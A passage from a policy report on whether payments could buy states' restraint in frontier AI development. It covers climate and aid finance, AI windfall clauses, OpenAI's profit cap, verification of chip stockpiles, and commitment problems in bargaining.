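Critics dispute even that, because the governments never agreed on what should count. The total includes private investment that public money helped to attract. Loans made up more than two-thirds of the public finance in 2022, and the OECD counts them at face value, so a loan of $100 million adds $100 million to the total even though the borrower must repay it. The charity Oxfam counted only the part of the finance that amounts to a gift, made other adjustments, and estimated the real support in 2022 at $28 billion to $35 billion. Governments had also promised "new and additional" money, but without an agreed baseline nobody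 could show how much of it would have gone to the same countries anyway, as ordinary aid.

The goal that replaced it is larger but no more precise. In 2024 governments agreed on at least $300 billion a year by 2035, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–22 November 2024* (2024). The money can come from public or private sources, with developed countries "taking the lead".

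Funds that ask governments for specific sums have struggled too. IIED's *Putting pledges into practice* reports that the Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries cope with climate change, has missed its target of $300 million a year since 2022, and that donors pledged only $134.93 million at the 2025 climate summit. The United States pledged $6 billion in all to the larger Green Climate Fund and paid $2 billion before the Trump administration cancelled the rest in 2025. When the fund's board discussed its next round of contributions in July 2026, developed countries cited their tight budgets and developing countries cited the treaties, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia.

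### A levy that companies may ignore

The Cali Fund is meant to raise money from companies rather than governments. Drug, cosmetics and seed companies use genetic sequences from plants, animals and microbes, and can often download them free from public databases. In 2024 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that large companies that profit from this data should contribute 1 percent of their profits or 0.1 percent of their revenue to the fund. At least half of the money is meant to go to indigenous peoples and local communities. The fund pays for conservation generally, so it is closer to benefit sharing than to paying for restraint.

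The percentages are only a guide, and the decision does not oblige any company to pay. Supporters had hoped for around $1 billion a year. The fund opened in February 2025 and received its first contribution that November, $1,000 from a British start-up called TierraViva AI.

A company that pays gets some protection against further claims for using the data, but its competitors can avoid the cost. National laws could make the levy compulsory, and companies may be waiting to see whether governments pass them. AI companies that pledge to share future profits would be at a similar disadvantage if their competitors didn't.

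### Aid budgets in 2025 and 2026

In 1970 the UN General Assembly asked rich countries to spend 0.7 percent of their national income on aid. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden reached that level in 2024. The main donor countries together gave about 0.33 percent, down from around 0.5 percent in the early 1960s. Donors have become much richer since then without giving a larger share of their income, so a country made rich by AI might not give a larger share either.

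Aid has also been falling. Devex's *What did donors spend on multilateral aid in 2024* puts total aid that year at $220.8 billion, of which $90.8 billion went through international bodies such as the UN and the World Bank. Aid through these bodies fell by almost 16 percent from the year before, mainly because of cuts by the United States and Germany. A third of the main donors announced further cuts in 2025, and most of those plan to keep cutting through 2027, according to the OECD's *Funding to the multilateral development system*. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in July 2025, and Britain is reducing its aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income. The UN's proposed AI fund would compete for the same shrinking budgets.

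Even money that a legislature has approved may not arrive. The Biden administration pledged $6 billion for 2023–2025 to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Think Global Health's *The United States Maintains Its Global Fund Commitment* reports that the United States has paid only $3.12 billion, although Congress had approved the necessary spending.

Payments for AI restraint could be much larger than any of this. At 20 percent growth, even the small state with a 30 percent chance of success would need to be paid 1.2 percent of the payer's output by year ten. That is more than three times the share of income that donors now give to all developing countries combined. Military budgets suggest that a government might pay more readily for its own safety than for foreign aid, but it would have to persuade voters that the money was buying safety.

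### Why some promises held

| Arrangement | Basis for the amount | Who was supposed to pay | When the money was due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund | Extra cost of compliance, with ceilings per kilogram | Developed members, on the UN scale | In instalments, with progress reports |
| Yasuní-ITT | Half of Ecuador's expected oil revenue | Any willing donor | While the oil stayed in the ground |
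| Norway's forest payments | $5 per tonne of avoided emissions, up to a limit | Norway, under its own pledge | After measured results |
| Climate finance | A round number from negotiations | Developed countries jointly | Every year from 2020 |
| Cali Fund | A suggested share of profits or revenue | Large companies, if they chose | No fixed date |

Assigning each payer a share seems to help, because each government can then see what it owes and whether others are paying. The ozone payments had assigned shares, while the climate goal and Ecuador's plan did not. But Norway paid Brazil in full under a voluntary pledge, so a formal duty to pay is not essential when a single rich government is committed. Paying for results did not guarantee success, since Norway did this in both Brazil and Indonesia.

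A price that experts can calculate is also not enough. Ecuador could estimate its lost revenue about as well as any oil company, but it asked for billions from donors who had no part in setting the price. The Multilateral Fund covers the cost of changing equipment, which is usually far less than the value of the goods a factory makes. A factory that has switched to new chemicals also has little reason to switch back, so the bill eventually shrinks. The expert panel expects developing countries to need $600–700 million in 2033–2035, about half its current estimate, whereas the bill for AI restraint would rise.

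The payers' own interest in the restraint was probably the most important factor in whether they kept their promises, though five cases are too few to prove it. Rich countries also have an interest in a stable climate, but they have been much less willing to pay for it than for the ozone layer. Climate finance costs hundreds of times as much per year, and any one government's contribution makes little difference to the result. A state paying for restraint on AI would be in a better position if it faced one dangerous rival, because its money could then make a large difference to its own safety. But its interest would last only as long as the rival remained dangerous.

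None of these payers was growing explosively compared with the countries it had promised to pay. In the ozone case, the recipients were often catching up. China's economy was about 6 percent the size of America's in 1991, at market exchange rates, and nearly two-thirds of its size by 2024. As Chinese industry grew, a return to the old chemicals would have done more damage, so the payers had a stronger reason to keep China in the agreement. In an AI bargain, the payer would be pulling ahead, and the recipient's threat to resume its programme could weaken each year.

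## Could AI companies' windfall pledges supply the money?

A company's windfall pledge, unlike government funding, needs no yearly vote in a legislature. The company also gives up little by promising a share of extreme profits it will probably never earn. If one company came to dominate AI, its payments could reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But the main proposal would have companies pay whether or not any state held back, and a company's own government could claim the money first.

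### Brackets measured against world output

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), who received some of their funding from OpenAI, set out the idea in detail in *The Windfall Clause*. A company would sign a binding contract with a distributor, an organisation that would receive the money and spend it for the public good. The amount would depend on the company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the output of all countries combined. A share of output is a better measure of a windfall than a fixed dollar threshold, because a sum that looks enormous today might look ordinary in a much richer world. The profit would be divided into brackets, as in an income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket.

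| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company owes |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | Nothing |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent |
| Above 10 percent | 50 percent |

O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates only as an illustration. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 percent of world output, so it would have owed nothing. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only existing firm in the second bracket, and they found no company in history that reached the third. The small payments in the second bracket serve a legal purpose: a company that has already paid something will find it harder to argue later that it never accepted the duty.

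In the proposal's worked example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion (about $24 billion), and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is about $488 billion, or just under 10 percent of its profit.

That is more than twice what donors gave in foreign aid in 2024, but small compared with the price of restraint. If the company's home country produced a quarter of world output, the payment would equal about 0.7 percent of that country's output. In the example of 20 percent growth, a state of equal size with a 30 percent chance of success needed 24 percent of that output by year ten, and a state one-twentieth the size needed 1.2 percent. To supply the 24 percent, a single company would need profits of about 18 percent of world output, or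 nearly three-quarters of its home country's economy.

Competition between AI companies would reduce the payments further. If two companies earned $2.5 trillion each, both would stay in the second bracket and together owe about $45 billion, less than a tenth of what one company would owe on the same total profit. The clause therefore raises large sums only if profits are very concentrated.

### Why a company might sign before it is rich

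A company that signs early benefits immediately and pays much later, if ever. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a signatory to gain goodwill from customers and to recruit more easily among researchers who care about the social effects of their work. They cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than those with a poor one. Governments might also be less inclined to seize a company that had promised to share its gains, or to tax it heavily.

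They estimate the cost of signing by supposing that a company has a 1 percent chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060 and would then owe $488 billion every year forever. They discount future payments by 10 percent a year, since a dollar due decades from now costs a company much less than a dollar due today. The expected cost of the whole commitment is then about $649 million in today's terms. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor in 2015, gave about two-thirds as much that year alone.

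The estimate rises sharply as the windfall gets closer. By the same method, a company with a 30 percent chance of reaching those profits in ten years would face an expected cost of about $510 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a company with a clear prospect of a windfall would be less likely to sign, so they consider the project urgent.

### Is such a promise lawful?

Company directors must act in the company's interests, and giving away hundreds of billions of dollars looks like a breach of that duty. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Delaware courts generally defer to directors' business decisions, even when the benefit to the company is uncertain. But they expect gifts to be reasonable, and they use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10 percent of taxable income, as a guide.

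The payment in the $5 trillion example would come close to that limit, and payments on larger profits would exceed it. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, months after investors had valued the company at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. That would have been absurd pay for the head of a company that small, but nobody knew in 2005 how much Facebook would grow.

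Shareholders would also usually have only three years after the company signs to bring a claim in Delaware, and courts there would be reluctant to stop payments that an innocent recipient had a contractual right to receive. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court had struck down a company's gift, although they admit that judges might treat such an unusual contract differently. The argument is strongest for a company with little chance of a windfall, since a front-runner that signed shortly before one could not claim that the expected cost was small.

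### Ways out of the contract

A signatory could try to move its profits to a sister company that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries. The signatory could also try to pay the money to shareholders first, but company law requires it to set aside what it owes before it pays dividends. Selling its AI business to an outsider would not do much to avoid the pledge, because the sale price would count as profit.

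Investors could avoid the clause more easily by putting their money into a rival that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making signatories attractive to investors again by letting them sell new shares with a prior claim on windfall profits. But any windfall profits paid to those shareholders would leave less for the distributor.

The harder problem is that a company that owed these sums would be among the world's most powerful organisations. It could outspend its opponents in court, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the company pay the distributor's legal costs, and giving the distributor an ownership stake in the company and access to any AI that might help the company win the case. Shares held abroad could also serve as a guarantee to another state. They accept that none of this would be enough if the rule of law broke down.

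### Would companies stay in once they knew who was ahead?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) tests whether such a clause could make a race between companies safer. It builds on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each company has a capability, which is how fast it could build transformative AI without precautions, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The company with the highest score wins, and its level of safety is the chance that the world avoids a disaster. The prize is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0.

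The losers' feelings about the winner also matter. The model calls this enmity, *e*. At 0, a company is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, while at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. When the companies know one another's capabilities, the winner chooses

safety = lead ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1

where the lead is the gap in capability between the top two companies. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

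A windfall clause makes the winner give a share *t* of the prize to good causes. Companies value the donated part at 1 − *d*, so *d* is 0 if they like giving the money away as much as keeping it. The clause lowers the enmity that drives the race to

*e* × (1 − *t*) ÷ (1 − *td*)

If the winner must give away everything, this falls to zero. No company then gains by cutting corners to come first, and the winner chooses full safety.

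Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. In their main example, two companies decide before they know their capabilities, which can fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and enmity is 0.5. Without a clause, the race ends in disaster about 23 percent of the time and each company's expected payoff is about 0.58. If the winner gives away the whole prize, there is no disaster and each company gets 1 − *d*. Both do better by signing if *d* is no more than about 0.4, meaning they value a donated dollar at 60 cents or more.

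This limit rises as the race becomes more dangerous, for example because more companies enter or their abilities are closer together. Companies then have more to gain from safety and will accept a clause whose good causes they like less. A company might well value medical research at 60 cents on the dollar, but it would probably value money for a rival government much less. Companies could therefore be less willing to accept a clause that paid for restraint than one that funded hospitals.

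Bova and colleagues then ask whether a company would want to leave once everyone knew who was ahead. They find that companies usually have at least as much reason to join at this stage as before, and conclude that an early promise is credible. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead in the main example and *d* is 0.4. Its payoff is 0.4 without the clause and 0.6 if it gives everything away, so it stays. A weaker clause, under which it gives away about 71 percent, would also produce full safety and would raise its payoff to 0.71.

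A company with a larger lead has less reason to stay. If it is 0.4 ahead, it can expect 0.8 without the clause, so it would prefer to leave. If it is 0.5 or more ahead, it would choose full safety anyway, and the clause would only cost it money. In the main example, the leader is more than 0.3 ahead in about 72 percent of races, and would do better without the full pledge in all of them. Such leads are much rarer when the companies are closely matched. The model's results are thus encouraging for close races, but a restraining state would be dealing with a payer that was already far ahead and extending its lead.

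The model also assumes that the winner pays. Once a company has built its AI and avoided disaster, the promise can no longer affect safety. If *d* is 0.4, the winner then gets 0.6 by honoring the promise and 1 by breaking it. Bova and colleagues call such a default the largest worry about credibility but do not model it. They argue that companies gain so much from a working clause that they have strong reasons to find ways to bind themselves, but this does not show that they would succeed.

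### OpenAI's profit cap

O'Keefe and colleagues cited OpenAI as a precedent. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise billions of dollars for computing. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The company negotiated later caps with each investor. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", according to the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

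The cap resembled a windfall clause because it let investors keep only ordinary profits. But the nonprofit would have received the rest only after investors had reached their limits, and OpenAI did not promise any of it to other countries.

OpenAI gave up the cap before it produced a windfall. Its *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* explains that in late 2024 the company planned to switch to ordinary shares so it could raise money on conventional terms. In a May 2025 letter, OpenAI argued that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

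OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received 26 percent of its shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

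These terms may give the Foundation more money than the cap would have if OpenAI is only moderately successful, because the Foundation's shares gain value from the start. They probably give it less in a windfall, because under the cap the nonprofit would have received every dollar after investors reached their limits. A 26 percent stake brings it 26 cents of each of those dollars, plus whatever the extra shares are worth.

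OpenAI's *Our structure* lists no duty to distribute profits abroad. The OpenAI Foundation's mission is to benefit all of humanity, so it could choose to spend money in other countries. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced that the Foundation would first commit $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks. This work could help people everywhere, but it doesn't give foreign governments a share they can claim.

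OpenAI ended the cap with the agreement of its own board and after talks with two American attorneys general. It had warned in 2019 that it might update the arrangement as the world changed, so it did not break a contract. But foreign governments had no vote, and a state that had stopped its AI programme in the hope of sharing OpenAI's profits could not have prevented the change.

### Americans claim a share first

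By 2026 American politicians were arguing over how to share AI profits among Americans. In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time tax on companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI revenue, payable in shares equal to half their equity. Aruba Today's *Bernie Sanders pushes 50-percent public stake in AI giants* puts the fund's value at about $7 trillion. A yearly dividend of 5 percent would distribute $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

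Companies would also have to separate their AI operations from their other businesses within 90 days, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. This would make AI profits easier to identify and therefore easier to share, at home or abroad. But Sanders said the benefits "will be shared by the American people" (Quartz, 2026). He also wants the public to be able to refuse harmful AI developments through the shares his fund would hold.

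The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and a tax of this size would face fierce opposition. But some people who agree with him on little else support the wider idea. President Trump has proposed that the government take stakes in AI companies. According to Fortune (2026), his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, would use such shares to fund Trump Accounts, which are savings accounts for American children. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that taxes on AI companies could pay for a universal basic income.

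OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund, among other ideas. The fund would invest in AI companies and the broader economy and give every citizen a stake in the growth, including people who own no shares. The Decoder notes that the paper concentrates on the United States, although it adds that solutions "must ultimately be global".

These funds would draw on the same profits as a windfall pledge. If Sanders's tax diluted all of OpenAI's owners equally, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26 to 13 percent. Voters already receiving $1,000 a year from AI companies would also resist sending part of it to a foreign rival.

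### What a pledge lacks as payment for restraint

O'Keefe and colleagues outline three ways to spend the money. Experts could award grants to the projects that do the most good, a trust could treat everyone alive as an equal beneficiary, or a fund could use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals. None of these would reward a state for holding back. Under the trust, $488 billion a year would come to about $60 per person at today's world population. People in China would together receive about $84 billion a year, whether China closed its frontier AI programme or doubled it.

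A distributor could make its payments depend on restraint, but it would then need inspectors, a definition of restraint and the authority to decide when a government had broken its promise. A charity would struggle to do this in a way that satisfied two rival powers. The contract would also be between the company and the distributor, so a state that held back on AI could not enforce it unless its terms gave the state that right.

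The timing is also a problem. A state loses income from the first year it holds back, while the company owes nothing until its profits exceed 0.1 percent of world output. If no company ever earned a windfall, the state would have given up its programme without compensation.

The company's home government can also change the value of the pledge by taxing the company. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a private contract cannot override a tax. To avoid charging a company twice, they tentatively suggest that an appropriate tax could replace its payments under the clause, and that an independent international body could decide which taxes qualified. They would not want a badly designed national tax to replace a global clause. But the government could still collect a tax that the body rejected, and the company would then have to pay both or try to escape the contract.

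A government could also block payments abroad. The United States already uses sanctions to prevent American companies from paying particular people and organisations abroad, and it could use them to stop a company from paying a distributor that gave money to China. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest setting up several trusts in different countries, so that no single government could seize everything. This would protect money that the company had already handed over, but the company's government could still block the next year's payment.

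The home government could make a pledge more useful by requiring its AI companies to pay and making the payments conditional on another state's restraint. But the restraining state would again have to trust the government that was pulling ahead of it in AI.

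## Would the payments buy restraint?

A payer could raise the money, deliver it on time and still get little restraint in return. Most states could not build frontier AI anyway, so paying them to abstain changes nothing. Paying only the states that could build it gives others a reason to develop the capability so that they qualify for payment. A state that takes the money may also keep working in secret, or use what it receives to rebuild the programme it gave up.

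### Countries that were never going to build it

A payment is additional if it changes what the recipient does, rather than rewarding what it would have done anyway. Payments to a country with no frontier programme are not additional today. They might become so later, as dangerous models become cheaper to build, but by then the payer would have paid for years without getting any restraint.

A better reason to pay such countries is that others might use their territory for forbidden research. MIRI, in a post defending its draft agreement, points out that a coalition's members have to spend money monitoring every country outside it. Companies could move their research there, and some of the few people able to advance frontier AI might follow. MIRI proposes offering outsiders supervised use of the coalition's computing clusters, and giving poorer countries technical help and some money towards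 their costs.

This argument is convincing for a country with cheap electricity, large data centres or many engineers. It is weaker for a country with none of these, since a developer who moved there would have to bring in thousands of chips, and a coalition that tracked chips would probably notice. In either case, the payer is buying access for inspectors and a promise not to host other people's projects. The country gives up little by agreeing to these, so the payment can be small. It could cover only the extra cost of compliance, as the Multilateral Fund does.

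Trade rules might secure restraint without any payment. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe a plan in which an international body would certify countries that met its safety standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the United States and China both took part, most other countries would find it hard to stay out.

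### Starting a programme in order to sell it

Suppose a country could start a frontier programme for $10 billion. It estimates a 5 percent chance of winning a $100 billion prize, so the programme has an expected value of $5 billion and the country does not build it. A richer state then announces that it will pay countries to close dangerous programmes, and it would pay up to $25 billion to close this one if it were built.

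The country now spends the $10 billion. It cannot get that money back, so it will accept anything above $5 billion to close the programme, and the payer will pay anything below $25 billion. If they settle halfway, at $15 billion, the country is $5 billion better off than if it had never started. The payer has spent $15 billion to stop a programme that would not have existed without its offer.

The country will start a programme if it expects to get back more than its $10 billion. With a 50 percent chance of the $15 billion buyout, it would break even. A payer that could hold the price near $5 billion would remove the incentive to start, but a frightened payer is in a poor position to bargain. If the payer never bought the programme out, the world would have one more frontier programme.

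Some refrigerant factories appear to have produced more of a waste gas when they could earn credits for destroying it. Under a United Nations scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism, factories in China and India earned carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant. The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas. The scheme excluded new factories, but existing ones could still change how they ran. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

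The payer could limit the damage by compensating only programmes that existed before the talks began, much as the Multilateral Fund refuses to pay for newer factories. The cutoff has to be in the past, since a future one would set off a rush to meet it. Other governments would also have to believe that the payer would turn latecomers away, even though their programmes would be just as dangerous. Threatening latecomers with sanctions or a loss of chip supplies would make the refusal more credible.

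Paying by population removes the temptation completely, because a new AI programme does not add any people. But the payer could not afford a rate high enough to buy a close rival's restraint. In the earlier example of 20 percent growth, a rival of the payer's size with a 30 percent chance of success needed 24 percent of the payer's output in year ten. China has about 1.4 billion of the roughly 7.9 billion people outside the United States, so if China were that rival, paying everyone abroad at the same rate per person would cost about 135 percent of the payer's output.

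Flat membership benefits, such as equal access to a computing cluster, have the same advantage and the same limit. The most workable design probably combines modest flat benefits for most countries with separately negotiated payments for a short, closed list of states that already had serious programmes. A state on the list could still exaggerate its programme to get a larger payment, so the payer should base the amount on records from before the talks, such as past chip purchases.

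### What can inspectors see?

The payer needs to know how many AI chips the restraining state has, where they are and what they are running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking what a state declares from finding what it hides. It describes six methods inspectors could use: security features inside the chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, sensors that measure such things as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying.

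The methods that depend on people are available now, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the devices.

Hidden data centres are a harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites can usually identify a site with the equivalent of 10,000 of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips, mainly from its cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 has cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. If a state actively concealed its work, the paper could not rule out a secret site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

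How much a hidden site matters depends on what the state has promised. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set limits on training runs ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The table uses an assumed speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed.

| Chips at the hidden site | How easy it is to find | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
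|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Looks like ordinary commercial equipment | 290 days | 790 years |
| 1,000 | Hard to tell from a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Usually visible, unless the state conceals it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

A site that looks like a hospital could therefore break the lower limit in a month. This helps explain why Scher and colleagues would ban keeping more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, since 16 would take about five years to break that limit. The higher limit is much easier to police. A payer that only wants to keep a rival away from the frontier can concentrate on very large sites, while one that wants to prevent every dangerous model has to look for small ones too.

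Both tasks get harder as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues report that the same work needs about a third as much computing each year. At that rate, work that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four.

Tracking chips from the factory would help more than better satellites. Only a few companies make the essential parts, so inspectors could follow each new chip to its data centre and would have to search only for chips sold before the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group, showing who owns 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. They expect further work to reduce the number unaccounted for to roughly a million.

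MIRI's draft agreement also allows inspections of suspected sites within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But its executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and the council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Conditional transfers would be useful because the payer could withhold the next instalment until the inspectors got in.

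### How good does detection have to be?

Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two countries that have both paused AI development. In its worked example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1, and a secret advance that the other side fails to answer is worth 3.2. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the two countries return to the race. If the probability of catching it in time is *p*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p*, which is less than the value of keeping the agreement when *p* is above about 32 percent.

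Gan's model does not include payments, but it is easy to add one. Suppose the restraining state receives an extra 0.5 unless inspectors catch it cheating. Honest restraint is now worth 3, but undetected cheating is worth 3.7 because the cheater also receives the payment. The necessary chance of detection falls only to 26 percent. Without inspectors, cheating would be worth 0.7 more than restraint however large the payment was, so payments cannot replace verification.

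The values in Gan's example are illustrative, and a state might cheat even when it expects to lose by it. With a 32 percent chance of detection, a state that cheated would go undetected about two times in three. Cutting that to one in ten would take six times as much monitoring, which in Gan's example would cost far more than either country gained from the agreement.

Inspectors would also have to detect cheating faster as the pause went on. In the same model, a country that starts six months behind needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it cheats at once. If it waits two years, it needs less than six months, because both countries keep adding chips while they obey the rules. After about 19 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to about 32 months. If only the paid country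 paused, the payer would keep advancing, so a country that cheated would take longer to catch up and the payer would have more time to respond.

### Leaving and starting again

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, with an optional two-year extension, that lets a state leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, so members would have time to react if an outsider began one. Most of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites require longer notice.

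Four months suits a state that fears being overtaken but gives a payer little protection. A state that had kept its chips and engineers together could resume training on the day it left. Finke sees a similar weakness in a fixed end date, because developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing.

Scher and colleagues would make leaving much harder. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, either move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad under approved control or permanently disable them. If it then pursued superintelligence, it would still face sabotage or attack. They acknowledge the concern that a state with AI chips might break out too quickly for others to stop it, whereas one that had to rebuild the whole supply chain might need a decade or more.

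These terms would protect the payer, but a state that holds back should ask a high price for accepting them, since it could no longer threaten re-entry if the payments stopped. One compromise would be to let a state keep its chips if it left because the payer had stopped paying, but require it to give them up if it left while the payments were up to date.

If the computing needed to train a given model fell to a third each year, then after five years a state that had kept its chips could rebuild the model it had abandoned with about 1/240 of the original computing, provided it could learn the methods others had developed. By then, the payer would be five years further ahead.

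### Could the recipient turn the benefits back into AI?

Money is fungible, which means a government can use one dollar as easily as another. Suppose it spends $20 billion of its own money on hospitals and then receives a $10 billion grant for hospitals. It can move $10 billion of its own money into chips or missiles, and an auditor would still find that every dollar of the grant had gone to hospitals.

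Restrictions on how a government spends the grant therefore protect the payer very little. Control over chips protects it better, because a government that cannot buy untracked chips will struggle to turn cash into a frontier AI programme. The government could still spend the money on missiles, and its neighbours might reasonably worry about that. The payer might reply that the government would have had the money anyway if its own AI programme had succeeded, but that success was never certain.

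Paying researchers directly would make diversion harder. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994 to give former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work. They estimate that the world's leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Paying each of them $1 million a year to do something else would cost $5 billion a year, far less than compensating even a small state for losing growth of 20 percent a year. The state could not easily restart its programme while its best people were working elsewhere.

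Shared chips and models can help a forbidden programme more directly, as some nuclear assistance helped weapons programmes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a state in control of its data centres might disguise training as ordinary use of a finished model, or split a large training run across several small sites. Slowing the connections between chips could block large training runs while still letting people use existing models, but the paper finds many drawbacks to this. Cloud rental remains safer for the payer.

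Access to a strong model is also a form of technical help. Engineers can use it to write code for a new model, or train the new model on its answers. In Gan's scenario, knowledge spreading from the leader accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, although Gan infers this figure from other modelling assumptions rather than measuring it. If the true share is close to that, a payer that shared its best models could undo much of the restraint it was paying for. This is another reason to offer only the older or more specialised models that Justen suggests.

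### Does a dangerous state deserve more than a poor one?

A payer that followed these rules would send most of its money to China. A poor country that had never threatened anyone would get some computing time and help with the cost of inspections. This looks like a reward for being dangerous, and governments that felt cheated might refuse to join.

The usual defence is that the payment compensates for a loss. A poor country with no AI programme loses little by promising not to start one, and it gains as much safety as anyone else when a dangerous programme closes. But this defence assumes that the present distribution of wealth and technology is a fair starting point. China has a programme to give up for payment partly because it is large and already fairly rich, while the poorest countries face the same risk of catastrophe and did almost nothing to create it. A permanent promise also takes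 away a choice that a poor country might want later, so its promise should be short and renewable, or the payment should be larger.

The payer could answer much of this objection by keeping two budgets, one for restraint and one for need. The budget for need would be much smaller. If AI raised American growth only to 3.5 percent, a rival of equal size with a 30 percent chance of success would need about $1.8 trillion in year ten to hold back. A grant of $50 a year to each of the roughly 700 million people in low-income countries would cost $35 billion, or about 2 percent of that. Making the grant depend on membership would give those countries' governments a reason to admit inspectors, but it would also cut off poor people whose governments refused.

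## Why might a payer that is growing fast stop paying?

A payer that pulls far enough ahead no longer has to fear its rival, so it may stop paying. A rival that expects this may refuse the deal. Political scientists worked out this commitment problem while trying to explain why states go to war.

### Bargains that fail although both sides want them

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war is destructive. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 40. Fearon finds two main reasons why sensible governments might still fight. One is that they may hide or exaggerate their strength to get better terms, and so misjudge each other. The other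 is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal, even if they agree about everything else.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces this distrust to four conditions, all of which would be present in a deal that pays one state to stop developing AI.

- Neither side can bind itself to a future division of the benefits. No court could make the United States pay China, or make China stay out of the race.
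- Each side can use some kind of power to secure a share for itself. In a dispute over territory it can attack, and in an AI deal the restraining state can re-enter the race.
- Using that power destroys part of what the two sides are dividing. A race duplicates expensive work and adds to the risk of catastrophe.
- The share that each side could secure changes over time. While one state holds back and the other carries on, the payer's share grows.

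Suppose AI will produce gains of 100 over the next ten years, 10 of them in the first year. If the two states raced now, the payer could expect 45 and the other state 35, and the race would waste the remaining 20. If the other state held back for a year, the payer could then secure 80 of the 90 still to come. So the payer can offer all 10 of the first year's gains and promise 10 more later. Nobody would believe a larger promise, because keeping it would leave the payer with less than the 80 it could take by breaking it. The offer totals 20, so the other state does better by racing, from which it can expect 35.

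Powell expresses this as a general condition. If the future counts as much as the present, a deal fails when

M₁(later) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

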